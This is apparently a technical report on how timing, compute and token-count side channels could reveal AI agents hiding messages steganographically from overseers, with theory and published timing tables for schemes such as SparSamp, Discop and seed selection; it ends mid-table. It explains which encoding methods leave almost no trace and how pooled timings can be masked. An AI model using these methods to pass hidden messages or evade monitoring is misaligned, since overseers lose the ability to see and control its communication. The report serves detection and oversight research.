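# Timing, compute and token-count side channels as evidence of hidden computation in AI agents

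## What matching outputs conceal and what they leave measurable

Steganography hides a message inside something that looks innocent, so that an onlooker does not suspect the message exists. Encryption hides only the content, so an onlooker can still see that a secret message was sent. Language models have made steganography much stronger, because a program that can compute the probability of every next word can also hide a message in fluent text without changing those probabilities. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with some independence, could in principle use the same technique to pass information to another agent while its overseers are monitoring it.

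No examination of such text would expose the message. But hiding a message, recovering it and reasoning in secret all require computation, which takes time, uses power and leaves counts and records behind. A side channel is information that a computation gives off in these ways rather than through its intended output. A trace is a measurable difference that hidden work leaves in a side channel. Whether an investigator can hope to find a trace depends first on how much the guarantee about the text covers.

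### How a model generates text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A typical vocabulary holds around 50,000 tokens or more (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025, *SparSamp*). To produce one token, the computer runs the model's network once over the text so far. This run, called a forward pass, yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Separate code, called the sampler, then picks one. The simplest sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1, then adds up the tokens' probabilities in vocabulary order until the total exceeds that number. The token where it stops joins the text, and the cycle repeats. The forward pass takes nearly all the time; Wang and colleagues describe the sampler's share as negligible.

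The random numbers usually come from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a short starting number, called the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can in principle repeat the sampler's choices. Many models also generate reasoning tokens to work through a problem before answering. Providers often hide these tokens from the user but still count them.

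The sampler is the natural place to hide a message. If the sender mixes encrypted message bits into the random numbers used to choose tokens, the choices look as random as before, and a receiver who shares the model and the seed can recover the bits from the tokens.

### The prisoners' problem and perfect security

Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, posed the standard version of the problem in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells need to plan an escape, but they can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry and the warden reads. The warden allows the messages because he hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forgery, and he will stop the exchange if he suspects a hidden meaning.

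The idea came from systems for verifying a nuclear test ban, where the country hosting the channel wants assurance that the messages contain only what both sides agreed. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives a one-bit example in which two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same innocent message. The host decrypts whichever one arrives and finds the message it expected. The receiver also notes which ciphertext arrived, and so learns one extra bit.

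Christian Cachin gave the warden's task a statistical form in 1998. Let P be the reference distribution, the probabilities with which an honest system would produce each possible output, and let Q be the distribution of outputs that carry a message. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

D(P || Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over all outputs y. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In Cachin's definition, steganography is perfectly secure when this divergence is zero.

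No test on outputs can distinguish honest outputs from message-carrying ones when the divergence between their distributions, P and Q, is zero. A test is defined by the set A of outputs that raise the alarm, so its false-alarm rate is P(A) and its detection rate is Q(A). Because P and Q are identical, these rates are equal, and a tester who sees honest and message-carrying outputs equally often is right with probability ½[1 − P(A)] + ½Q(A) = ½.

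Experiments are consistent with the algebra. In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, Yan and Murawaki (2026) used three language models and trained three text classifiers to separate message-carrying text from ordinary text of the same length. Accuracy ranged from 47.7 to 52.6 percent, and three human judges did no better. Other schemes can also achieve zero divergence. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) contains a theorem that an encoding procedure is perfectly secure exactly when it is a coupling, a joint distribution of the encrypted message and the text that leaves the distribution of each unchanged.

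Outputs that only nearly match the ordinary distribution conceal less than they seem to. For long sequences, Cachin also proposed a looser condition that requires only the divergence per symbol to shrink toward zero. Wang and Moulin object in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that the total divergence can still grow without limit, in which case the warden's error rate goes to zero and the word "perfect" is misleading. Yan and Murawaki measured an average divergence of 0.00195 bits per token for an older method on the small model GPT-2. Over 1,000 tokens that adds up to about 2 bits, at which point the usual bound (Pinsker's inequality) limits the best test only to about 91 percent accuracy. Real tests may be much less accurate, but the bound guarantees little secrecy at that length.

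### Exact equality and practical indistinguishability

Working schemes generally fall short of exact equality for a different reason, which is that their random numbers come from a seed. Their designers can instead prove computational indistinguishability, which *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) introduced to the field. Under this standard, any test that runs in a feasible amount of time must flag message-carrying text and honest text at nearly the same rate. The difference between the two rates must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key length. Hopper and colleagues proved that steganography of this kind exists if and only if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also assumes that such functions exist.

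The guarantee weakens from exact equality to computational security when pseudorandom numbers replace truly random ones. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (2009) starts from an analogue of the one-time pad, then gets computational security for longer messages by stretching a short shared seed with a pseudorandom generator. Yan and Murawaki prove zero divergence for truly uniform random numbers and give a separate, computational proof for the pseudorandom numbers their program draws. The main theorem of Wang and colleagues is also computational. A tester with unlimited computing power could try every seed and check whether any turns the text into a readable message. No real investigator can do this with a seed of reasonable length, so in practice inspecting the text won't reveal a hidden message under either kind of guarantee.

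A claim of perfect security has to count length as part of the output. Yan and Murawaki compare message-carrying text with honest text of the same length, but their encoder stops when the message is complete, while an honest model stops where its own probabilities lead it to stop. Someone who knew how long honest answers usually run might therefore have some evidence of a hidden message. Wang and colleagues' sampler avoids this problem by continuing to sample normally after the message is encoded, until the model generates its own end marker.

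All of this assumes that the tester knows the reference distribution, but nobody knows it for a model's written reasoning. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that collecting examples of benign reasoning requires already being able to tell which examples are benign. They instead look for evidence outside the message, by comparing how much a text improves the performance of its suspected receiver with how much it improves that of a trusted agent of similar ability who lacks the key. For example, if the text contains hidden hints for passing difficult unit tests, the receiver will pass more of them. This difference, the "steganographic gap", can be positive even when the text is statistically indistinguishable from benign text.

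### Adding a measurement to the output

Response time is also external to the message. In 2002, Hopper and colleagues defined a communication channel as a sequence of bits, each with a timestamp, and noted that an enemy might detect steganography by analysing the timing. KL divergence can be used to state exactly how much timing can add to the evidence from the message.

Let Y be the output, including its length, and let T be a measurement taken alongside it. T might be the response time, the energy used or the number of hidden reasoning tokens. What goes into T depends on the observer. An inside observer can read the serving system's own records, while an outside observer has only network traffic, timing and whatever counts the provider reports. P now describes outputs and measurements together for the honest system, and Q does so for the system with hidden work, both for the same prompts.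 Any joint probability splits into two factors, P(y,t) = P(y)P(t|y), and likewise for Q. Therefore

log [P(y,t) / Q(y,t)] = log [P(y) / Q(y)] + log [P(t|y) / Q(t|y)].

Averaging both sides over outputs and measurements drawn from P gives the chain rule:

D(P(Y,T) || Q(Y,T)) = D(P(Y) || Q(Y)) + E[D(P(T|Y) || Q(T|Y))],

where E is the average over Y drawn from P. IISc's *Lecture 19*, course notes from the Indian Institute of Science, proves the identity for general distributions, so it holds for continuous quantities such as time as well as for counts.

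The first term on the right measures the evidence in the text. Perfect security makes this term zero, so any evidence must be in the second term. With a pseudorandom scheme, the first term is nonzero and can even be large, because KL divergence does not depend on how hard a difference is to detect. But no feasible test can exploit that difference from the text alone, so useful evidence still has to involve T.

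The second term compares times for the same text. An agent that writes long answers will look slow because long answers take longer to produce. But if the honest system and the suspect system take equally long over any given text, P(T|Y) and Q(T|Y) are equal and the term is zero, however widely the raw times vary. Only variation that remains after conditioning on the text counts as evidence. The investigator therefore has to know how long honest work takes on comparable text, which requires a baseline measured on the same system doing work known to be honest. If nobody can confirm that the baseline work was honest, the circularity that Anwar and colleagues found in the reference distribution can recur here.

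Suppose a system gives a short answer A half the time and a long answer B the other half, and every response is either fast or slow. Hidden work does not change how often each answer appears. It sometimes delays A but does not affect the timing of B, which is usually slow anyway.

| What the investigator compares | Slow responses, honest | Slow responses, hidden work | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
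| Times when the output is A | 10% | 40% | 0.326 bits |
| Times when the output is B | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Times alone, ignoring the output | 50% | 65% | 0.068 bits |

For output A, the divergence is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.4), or 0.326 bits. Since A appears half the time, the second term of the chain rule is 0.163 bits per response. The outputs by themselves contribute nothing, so this is all the information available. An investigator who pools all the times and ignores the text keeps only 0.068 bits, about 42% of the total, because B's ordinarily slow responses mask part of the timing difference in A.

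Ignoring the text does not reduce accuracy on a single response, where the best rule is right 57.5 percent of the time with or without it. The loss appears over many responses, because the divergences of independent responses add up. Pooling times across texts can also erase the evidence completely. If the system with hidden work were slow on B only 60 percent of the time, perhaps because someone had tuned it to keep its average steady, half of all its responses would be slow, as in the honest system. The pooled times would then match, while times compared text by text would still yield 0.326 bits per response.

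### Side channels and covert channels

A sender can also deliberately encode a message in timing. Hopper and colleagues mention that two people could communicate through the times at which they send emails, whatever the emails contain. Wang and Moulin describe a pirate who encodes data stored on a computer by shifting the timing of packets leaving it. These are covert channels, in which someone chooses the delays to convey a message. In a side channel, the delays are a by-product of work done for another purpose and unintentionally reveal information to an observer. The older literature does not keep the two terms separate; Simmons, for example, called his deliberate one-bit channel both "covert" and a "side" channel.

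An overseer should handle messages sent through timing differently from accidental timing traces. Random delays added by the network would garble a message, and Wang and Moulin treat such jamming as a defence. But the same delays would also blur an accidental trace, which would help whoever is hiding the work. From here on, this report deals with side channels, where the overseer wants as little noise in the timing as possible.

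Someone who hides a message may also account for timing. *StegBlocks* (2015) applies Cachin's condition to the intervals between data units in a network scheme that hides messages in the order of those units. In a version where the sender waits for each segment's acknowledgement before sending the next, the intervals have the same distribution with and without a message. A careful design can therefore remove a timing trace as well as a textual one, although matching the distribution of each interval does not guarantee that the intervals match jointly with everything else an observer can record.

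## Predicting where a hidden message would cost extra work

Before measuring anything, an investigator can work out which kinds of hidden computation should leave a trace. An agent could reason in secret within the model's forward pass, in extra tokens that nobody reads, or in code that it runs through a tool. To hide a message in its text, a sender could replace the sampler, produce several drafts and send the one that encodes the message, or choose the seed. The receiver must also do some work. The added computation ranges from none to hundreds of times the ordinary amount.

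### Inside the forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that send every token through a stack of layers. In each layer the computer multiplies a list of numbers representing the token by large tables of learned numbers, the model's parameters. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts two operations per parameter. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts the full cost of a forward pass at roughly

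C ≈ 2N + 2Lnd

operations per token. Here N is the number of parameters (leaving out the table that turns tokens into numbers), L is the number of layers, n is the number of tokens in the context, and d is the width, meaning the length of the list that represents each token. The second term covers attention, the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a few of their sub-networks for any one token, and for them N should include only the active parameters.

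With 70 billion active parameters, 2N is 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. The formula does not depend on the text's content. A model that uses part of its network to plan something unrelated to its visible answer performs as many multiplications as one that does not, because only the values being multiplied differ. Hidden reasoning inside a standard forward pass should therefore leave no trace in the computing used, the response time or the token counts.

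Compute per token grows with context length. In a common design N is about 12Ld², so the ratio of the second term to the first is n/(12d). For a model of width 8,192, attention adds about 8 percent when the context is 8,192 tokens long and doubles the compute at about 98,000. According to *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), the operations outside attention do not depend on sequence length and take the same compute per token whether the model is reading a prompt or generating text. Even without hidden computation, a model can use twice as much compute per token on a very long document as on a short one, so an investigator should compare tokens at similar context lengths.

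Some models do more arithmetic for some tokens than for others. A model can skip layers for tokens that a small routing component marks as easy. It can also exit early, stopping at an intermediate layer once the prediction looks settled. Variable-depth models run the same block of layers more times for some tokens than for others. In any of these designs, hidden work could in principle use more layers than the visible text would explain, so it is worth recording how many layers run for each token.

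Speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or rejects several at once, also makes the compute per token uneven. Fleshman (2026) tried it in *STEALTH* with four drafted tokens per round, and the large models accepted 26 to 42 percent of them. The number of tokens produced per pass therefore depends on how well the small model predicts the text, even when there is no hidden work.

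A model could also hide a message with an unmodified sampler, but only by shifting its token probabilities, because it computes them before the sampler draws a random number. If the server logs those probabilities, the logs would contain some evidence of the message, even though the model did no extra computation.

### Extra tokens and tools

The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a model can perform in a single forward pass. A hidden calculation that needs more steps has to continue over further tokens. Each token adds 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations in the example, so 500 add 7 × 10¹³. The extra tokens should appear in the server's token count, and a later section covers what such counts can show about reasoning and filler tokens.

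An agent that can run code could instead move the work out of the model. For instance, a short script could encrypt a message or search for a text that carries it, adding very little to the total number of operations. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) counts 2N operations for every prompt and output token in one agent pipeline. The arithmetic for parsing, starting the interpreter and similar steps is negligible by comparison. An overseer who watched only the model's computation would probably miss the script, but the machine that ran it should have a record of the process, its running time and any network connections.

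### Replacing the sampler

Most practical schemes for hiding a message in a model's token choices change the sampler. A sampler that performs one operation for each of 140,000 vocabulary entries adds 1.4 × 10⁵ operations to the forward pass's 1.4 × 10¹¹, or one part in a million. Even a thousand operations per entry would add only 0.1 percent, so measuring total compute is a poor way to detect this kind of work.

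Response time may be a better sign of the extra work. A graphics processor (GPU) runs the forward pass on thousands of arithmetic units at once, while a simple sampler may go through the vocabulary one entry at a time on a single processor core. The next forward pass cannot start until the sampler has chosen a token, so the GPU has to wait.

A slow program that took 100 nanoseconds per entry would add 14 milliseconds to every token. Fleshman's models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, generated a token every 25 to 52 milliseconds on one GPU, so this delay would lengthen each step by 27 to 56 percent while barely changing the total amount of computation. Better code can run the sampler on the GPU too. The next section reports how much time real schemes add.

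A replaced sampler may also leave a timing pattern. In Fleshman's scheme, the sender runs the receiver's procedure on its own model every 12 tokens to check whether a receiver could already recover the message. An inside observer who timed each token separately might see a longer step at every twelfth token until the check succeeds. Averaging over the whole response would make this pattern harder to see.

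### Drafting repeatedly and sending one

A sender who cannot change the sampler or see the model's probabilities can still generate several texts and pick one. In the 2009 journal version of their paper, Hopper and colleagues use this method, called rejection sampling, to hide b bits at a time. Sender and receiver share a keyed hash, a function that turns any text into b bits that look random to anyone without the key. The sender draws texts until one hashes to the next b bits of the message. The receiver hashes that text to recover the bits and doesn't need the model. The distribution of the text stays the same because every text drawn has an equal chance of matching, whatever its content.

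That chance is 1/2ᵇ, so the sender needs 2ᵇ drafts on average. One bit takes 2 drafts, 8 bits take 256 and 16 bits take 65,536. The sender gives up after b × 2ᵇ drafts. For 8 bits, that limit is 2,048 drafts, and the chance of reaching it without a match is at most e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000.

The number of drafts also varies widely. For 8 bits, about 5 percent of messages would need 13 drafts or fewer and another 5 percent would need more than 765, whatever the final text says. If each draft is a complete response, the extra work should be one of the easiest traces to find, because the server would generate hundreds of times as many tokens as it delivered. Running the drafts in parallel would shorten the delay without reducing the computation.

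Spreading the message out makes the trace much smaller. The original 2002 scheme by Hopper and colleagues hides one bit in each block of text. A sender that used it to put 8 bits into eight paragraphs would need two drafts per paragraph on average, so it would generate only about twice as much text as it sent.

If the sender can only draw samples, the number needed grows exponentially with the number of bits hidden per document, whatever the method. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, proved that hiding w bits per document takes at least c × 2ʷ samples, where c approaches 1/(2e), or about 0.18, as secrecy and reliability approach perfection. In that limit, the minimum for 8 bits is about 47 samples. The bound does not apply to a sender who can read the model's probabilities, so a replaced sampler can need far less computation.

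A "document" in this theorem can be a whole response or a single token, and the trace depends heavily on which it is. In the scheme from *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (Pang and Bai, 2025), the sender draws many samples for each token from a model interface (API) that accepts a seed. The sender lists bit strings that could begin the message, derives a seed for each from the shared key, draws one token per string, and adds the true message's token to the text. The receiver repeats all the draws. Other strings may have produced the same token, so the receiver keeps every string that remains possible and uses later tokens to narrow them down. Unlike in rejection sampling, the sender never has to redraw, because any token drawn for the true message can be used.

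With a limit of 512 samples per token, this took 29.5 milliseconds per token on the Mistral model, the same as ordinary sampling. On two other models the difference was less than half a millisecond. Drawing again from the same probabilities takes almost no time, so all the draws for a token probably shared one forward pass in these tests.

The same scheme would be easy to notice on a remote API that returned one token per request. It maintains at least 256 candidate strings at each step, so a 500-token response would take at least 128,000 requests, all of which the provider could log.

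### Choosing the seed

A sender who controls the seed can hide a message without extra drafts or a different sampler. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the sender encrypts a 32-bit message so that it looks random, uses the result as the seed, and generates text with ordinary software. The software does the same work per token as it would with any other seed, so an investigator has nothing unusual to measure on the sending machine while it generates the text.

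The receiver does the extra work. For each token in the text, the sampler's random number must have fallen within an interval between 0 and 1 as wide as that token's probability. The receiver reruns the model to find these intervals, then tests all 2³² seeds (about 4.3 billion) and rejects those whose random numbers fall outside them. A token with probability one half rules out about half of the remaining wrong seeds, so after 32 such tokens about one would be left, and a few more tokens would normally rule it out. Tokens that were almost certain to appear rule out hardly any seeds.

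Mächtle and colleagues tested this on 750 texts of up to 500 tokens from six models. The receiver knew the prompt. They recovered the seed in 84.5 percent of cases, and successful recoveries took an average of 34 seconds on a single Nvidia H200 GPU. The success rate was 97 percent for English news stories but only 57 percent for computer code, where keywords, brackets and indentation are often nearly certain.

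When the receiver did not know the prompt, the search took about 12 seconds and usually succeeded with 600 to 800 tokens. The 12 seconds exclude rerunning the model, which takes as long as generating the text did. The sampling settings were also favourable. Recovery failed completely at a very low temperature, which makes the sampler favour the most likely tokens.

The method works only if the sender controls the seed and the receiver has the same model, the sampling settings and the exact, complete text. The range of seeds must also be small enough to search. One GPU can try 2³² seeds in 12 seconds, so trying every 64-bit seed would take it about 1,600 years, although a better search algorithm might shorten this. For now the channel carries 32 bits per response, enough to choose among prearranged plans or point to an entry in a public dataset but far too little for a document.

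An investigator could run the same search, but finding a seed would not show that the text hides a message. Text without a hidden message also has a seed if it comes from the same software, and an encrypted message used as a seed looks like any other random number. A record of who chose the seed would be more useful. An agent that only writes text normally can't control its own seed, but it might be able to set one when it calls another model through an API. If the provider sets the seed instead, the sender can't use this channel.

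### What the receiver has to do

Extracting a hidden message may leave a trace even when encoding it does not, if the investigator can observe the receiving machine. The size of the trace depends mainly on whether the receiver has to rerun the model.

A receiver can compute the keyed hash in rejection sampling without a model. *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that also lets the receiver decode without one, using only the text and the shared key. The sender breaks each token into a series of binary choices and makes each choice with a pseudorandom number. To send a 0, the sender places the two options in one order along the interval from 0 to 1, and to send a 1, the sender reverses them. The receiver regenerates the pseudorandom numbers and computes a score that tends to rise for one order and fall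 for the other. A single choice gives little evidence of the order, so the sender keeps encoding the same bit in further choices until the score is decisive.

This lets extraction take little compute but requires much longer texts. Fleshman cites a rate of 0.002 to 0.044 bits per token for the scheme, so a 32-bit message would need roughly 730 to 16,000 tokens.

Schemes that hide more information per token usually require the receiver to reconstruct the sender's probabilities, as the seed search does. Running the model over the text again takes about 2N operations per token of prompt and response, roughly as many as the sender used. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token response, the 70-billion-parameter model would need 2.1 × 10¹⁴ operations. An agent already processes any message it reads, but it does so after its own instructions, and extraction usually requires the sender's prompt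 instead. Extraction should therefore show up as a second pass over the same text under a different prompt.

That pass can be quick because the receiver already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel. Fleshman's receiver did this in 44 to 69 milliseconds, then took another 24 to 27 milliseconds to search for the message. Arithmetic coding, an older scheme that decodes the message from the exact position of each token's probability interval, took 3.7 to 5.5 seconds because its receiver had to regenerate the text one token at a time.

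Rounding prevents the older scheme from using the parallel shortcut. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Different GPUs add in different orders, and a single GPU's order changes when it processes a text in parallel rather than token by token. Fleshman ran the same models on an Nvidia H100 and an A6000 and found that about 0.8 to 1.4 percent of the probability at each position would have to move between tokens to make the two GPUs' distributions equal.

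Differences of this size broke both arithmetic coding and Discop, a more recent scheme that also needs exact probabilities. The receiver recovered every message when it repeated the sender's computation on the same type of GPU. It recovered none on the other type, and at most 1.5 percent with parallel processing on the same type. In both schemes, one wrong step makes all later steps wrong.

Two parties with different machines can still communicate, but they need either more time per token or more tokens. Running the models in 64-bit arithmetic let arithmetic coding work across both GPUs, but generation then took 2.5 to 5.5 times as long per token as with Fleshman's own scheme. That scheme spreads each part of the message over many tokens so that the receiver can tolerate errors. Given enough text, it recovered every message, even when the receiver used a model from a different family, but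 on 256-bit messages it carried only 0.37 to 0.43 bits per token, compared with 0.95 to 0.99 for arithmetic coding.

The seed search can also tolerate numerical mismatch. In tests where the prompt was unknown, Mächtle and colleagues generated the text on one type of processor and recovered the seed on another by looking for the seed that matched the most tokens, rather than all of them. Numerical mismatch therefore makes extraction harder but doesn't reliably prevent it.

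### Predicted traces

The table lists what to expect from each kind of hidden work. Most of the records in the last column are available only to an inside observer.

| Place | Predicted trace | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own forward pass | None in a standard transformer; possibly more layers in a variable-depth model | Layers run per token, where the number can vary |
| Extra hidden tokens | One more forward pass, with its time and computing, for each token | Server's count of all generated tokens |
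| Code run through tools | Processor time outside the model and a gap before its next step | Process, file and network logs on the tool's machine |
| Replaced sampler | Longer gaps between tokens, with total computing almost flat | Separate timings for forward pass and sampler; the sampler code in use |
| Repeated drafts of a whole response | About 2ᵇ times the usual generation for b bits, varying widely between messages | Tokens generated compared with tokens delivered |
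| Repeated draws of one token | Almost none if the draws share a forward pass; many requests if they do not | Random numbers used per token; API request log |
| Chosen seed | None in the sender's work per token | The seed, and who set it |
| Extraction that reruns the model | Second pass over the text, sometimes followed by a long search | Input-token counts and GPU jobs on the receiving machine |
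| Extraction from text and key alone | Very little for the receiver; with some schemes, a much longer text from the sender | Length of the text; process log on the receiving machine |

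## How much time message-encoding samplers add

In published timings, replacing the sampler usually lengthens the gaps between tokens, by anywhere from less than a tenth of a millisecond to several seconds per token. The delay depends on the scheme, the number of tokens the sampler chooses among and, to a surprising degree, the quality of the code.

### Timings on a small model

Wang and colleagues compared their scheme, SparSamp, with five older schemes on GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They ran the tests on one Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU with an Intel Xeon Gold 6330 processor and generated 100 to 200 tokens for each of 100 film reviews. The table gives their results when the sampler could pick any token in the vocabulary.

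| Sampler | Sampling time per token | Tokens per second | Bits hidden per token | Divergence from ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.641 ms | 133.6 | none | zero |
| SparSamp | 0.721 ms | 132.3 | 5.98 | zero |
| Meteor, unsorted | 2.26 ms | 111.7 | 4.17 | above zero |
| Arithmetic coding | 2.41 ms | 109.9 | 5.60 | above zero |
| Discop, unsorted | 10.4 ms | 52.8 | 2.24 | zero |
| Discop, sorted | 278 ms | 3.5 | 5.63 | zero |
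| ADG | 667 ms | 1.5 | 4.76 | above zero |
| iMEC | 2,000 ms | 0.5 | 4.13 | zero |
| Meteor, sorted | 5,000 ms | 0.2 | 4.95 | above zero |

With iMEC, a 200-token answer would take more than six minutes instead of 1.5 seconds, a delay the user would notice without measuring it. SparSamp adds 0.08 ms per token, about 1 percent of the 7.5 ms that GPT-2 takes to generate a token on this machine.

Ordinary sampling settings can change the time per token by more than that. When Wang and colleagues restricted the ordinary sampler to the most likely tokens, its speed fell from 133.6 to as low as 128.9 tokens a second, which added up to 0.27 ms per token without any hidden message. An investigator looking for SparSamp would therefore need a baseline with the same sampling settings.

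Slower schemes are not always more secure. Discop, iMEC and SparSamp leave the model's probabilities unchanged, while the other three preserve them only approximately. Arithmetic coding and Meteor, a related scheme from 2021, round probabilities to a limited number of binary digits. ADG (adaptive dynamic grouping) sorts tokens into groups that should have equal total probability, but real probabilities can almost never be divided evenly.

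The approximate schemes' divergence from the model's own distribution depends on the program. For sorted Meteor on GPT-2, Wang and colleagues measured an average divergence of about 0.000001 bits per token, while Yan and Murawaki measured 0.041, more than 30,000 times as much. A difference in numerical precision may explain the gap. At the larger divergence, an investigator could find a usable signal in a few hundred tokens of text, and timing would matter less.

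### Why time grows with vocabulary size

The slow samplers do extra work on every token the model might produce, most of which have almost no chance of appearing. The main purpose of this work is to hide more bits in each output token.

An ordinary sampler picks each token from a line running from 0 to 1. In Discop, the sender makes several shifted copies of that line and uses the message to choose one. If the copies give different tokens, the receiver can tell which copy the sender used. But when one token is very likely, most copies give that token, so the sender can hide little or nothing.

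The sorted version of Discop avoids this problem by turning one choice among 50,000 tokens into a series of choices between two branches. It builds a Huffman tree of the tokens by repeatedly joining the two least likely items, then walks down the tree. Building the tree takes about 50,000 joins for every token of text. The tree raises the hidden information from 2.24 to 5.63 bits per token, but sampling takes 27 times as long.

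In iMEC, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues published in 2023, the sender computes a coupling at each step, matching the probabilities of possible messages with those of possible tokens so that each token reveals as much as possible about the message. Wang and colleagues put the work at the order of N log N for a vocabulary of N tokens, which for GPT-2 is roughly 50,000 × 16, or 800,000 operations. At 2 seconds per token, each operation would take about 2.5 microseconds. That is slow for a modern processor but plausible for Python code that handles one item at a time, so much of the delay may come from the programming language.

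Sorted Meteor is slower still, because its reordering takes on the order of 2ᴴ × N steps for each token, where N is the vocabulary size and H is the entropy of the next token (how uncertain the choice is) in bits, rounded up. Entropy averaged 6 bits in this test, which means about 64 passes over the vocabulary for each token.

Shrinking the list of candidate tokens removes most of these delays. Many systems use nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. Wang and colleagues measured the following sampling times at three thresholds:

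| Sampler | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.95 | Full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.131 ms | 0.132 ms | 0.641 ms |
| SparSamp | 0.153 ms | 0.157 ms | 0.721 ms |
| Discop, sorted | 0.67 ms | 5.7 ms | 278 ms |
| iMEC | 3.6 ms | 14.6 ms | 2,000 ms |

At a threshold of 0.80, sorted Discop generated 123.5 tokens a second and the ordinary sampler 128.9. Even an old, inefficient scheme can therefore be hard to notice by timing on a system that normally samples from a short list. If the system normally samples from the full vocabulary, though, a sender who shortens the list to save time also removes unlikely tokens from the text, and a test on the text could detect the changed distribution.

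### How SparSamp keeps the extra work constant

SparSamp leaves the probabilities unchanged and changes only the random number. The sender reads a block of message bits as a fraction, adds it to the pseudorandom number and keeps only the fractional part of the sum. The ordinary sampler then uses the result as its random number.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the three-bit message 111, which corresponds to 7/8, and the pseudorandom number 0.575. They sum to 1.450, and the sampler uses the fractional part, 0.450. Only 110 and 000 would have led to the same token, so the receiver has three candidates left. For the next token, the sender spaces these candidates a third apart and adds the new fraction for 111 to a fresh pseudorandom number. In the example, this token leaves only 111.

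Checking every candidate would be hopeless for the 64-bit blocks in the main tests, since there are 2⁶⁴ of them. Even spacing makes that unnecessary. If a token covers the range from a to b, the pseudorandom number is r and there are N candidates, the number that lead to this token is

⌈(b − r)N⌉ − ⌈(a − r)N⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If the token in the example covers 0.3 to 0.6, this gives 1 − (−2) = 3. The sender needs two such roundings per token, however long the block or large the vocabulary. These and a few other simple operations account for the 0.08 ms, and compiled code would probably need much less.

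### Long messages and range coding

Rotation range coding, Yan and Murawaki's 2026 scheme, hides slightly more data per token than SparSamp, but the time it adds depends on the length of the message. It treats the whole message as one large integer. The sender starts with an interval containing every possible message and narrows it with each token until only one integer remains. Before each choice, a pseudorandom shift moves the message's position within the interval, which keeps the token probabilities identical to the model's.

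The program has to store the position with enough digits for the entire message. An 8,192-bit message is an integer of nearly 2,500 decimal digits. Ordinary computer arithmetic handles roughly 16, so Yan and Murawaki use slower high-precision arithmetic. The published algorithm also rescales every token's interval at each step, so the amount of computation grows with the vocabulary size.

With GPT-2 on an Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada GPU, hiding 128 bits took 0.082 seconds. Hiding 64 times as many bits (8,192) took 13.5 seconds, about 165 times as long. The speed stayed near 1,500 bits a second for messages of up to 1,024 bits, then fell to 605 bits a second at 8,192 bits.

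Some of this growth may not come from the hidden message. At about 5.9 bits per token, 8,192 bits need nearly 1,400 tokens, and a model takes longer per token when the text is long. Yan and Murawaki did not time ordinary generation at each length, so an investigator could not tell from these figures how much time the encoding itself added. A sender could split a long message into 1,024-bit pieces and avoid most of the slowdown.

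Changing the model can reverse the ranking of two schemes. On GPT-2, range coding hid 1,555 bits a second and SparSamp hid 1,268. On Llama-2-7b, range coding hid 146 and SparSamp hid 326. Dividing the bits per token by these Llama speeds suggests roughly 24 ms per token for range coding and 10 ms for SparSamp. Vocabulary size can't explain the difference, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 is smaller than GPT-2's.

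The same tests also show how much the older results depend on the code. On GPT-2, iMEC ran at 27 bits a second in Yan and Murawaki's tests, compared with 2.1 in Wang and colleagues' tests, and sorted Meteor ran at 25 compared with 1.1. SparSamp was only 1.7 times as fast in Yan and Murawaki's tests as in Wang and colleagues', so faster hardware accounts for little of the improvement in the other two methods.

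### Larger models

A larger model spends more time on each forward pass, so the same delay is a smaller share of the total. If a token takes 35 to 58 ms, as in the tests below, SparSamp's 0.08 ms adds about 0.1 to 0.2 percent. But an investigator's chances of detecting the delay depend on how it compares with the random variation in response times, not with their average.

In *Shimmer*, Bai, Pang and colleagues (2025) timed their scheme on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using Nvidia RTX 3090 GPUs. The sampler chose among the 100 most likely tokens. Each test covered 10,000 responses, and tests ran on the server one at a time to avoid disturbing the timing. On Llama 3, ordinary sampling took 34.7 ms per token, Shimmer 35.6 ms, unsorted Discop 37.1 ms and sorted Discop 177.5 ms. On the other two models, Shimmer added about 1.5 ms per token.

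In Shimmer, as in SparSamp, the sender adds the message to the random number and narrows an interval over several tokens. Shimmer's security proof allows for a tiny rounding error even with truly random bits, so its divergence is negligible rather than zero.

*Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) reports a broader comparison, run on two Nvidia A5000 GPUs. Each test had 1,000 responses of up to 800 tokens, and the sampler used the full vocabulary. Times are in milliseconds per token and include the forward pass.

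| Sampler | Mistral | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
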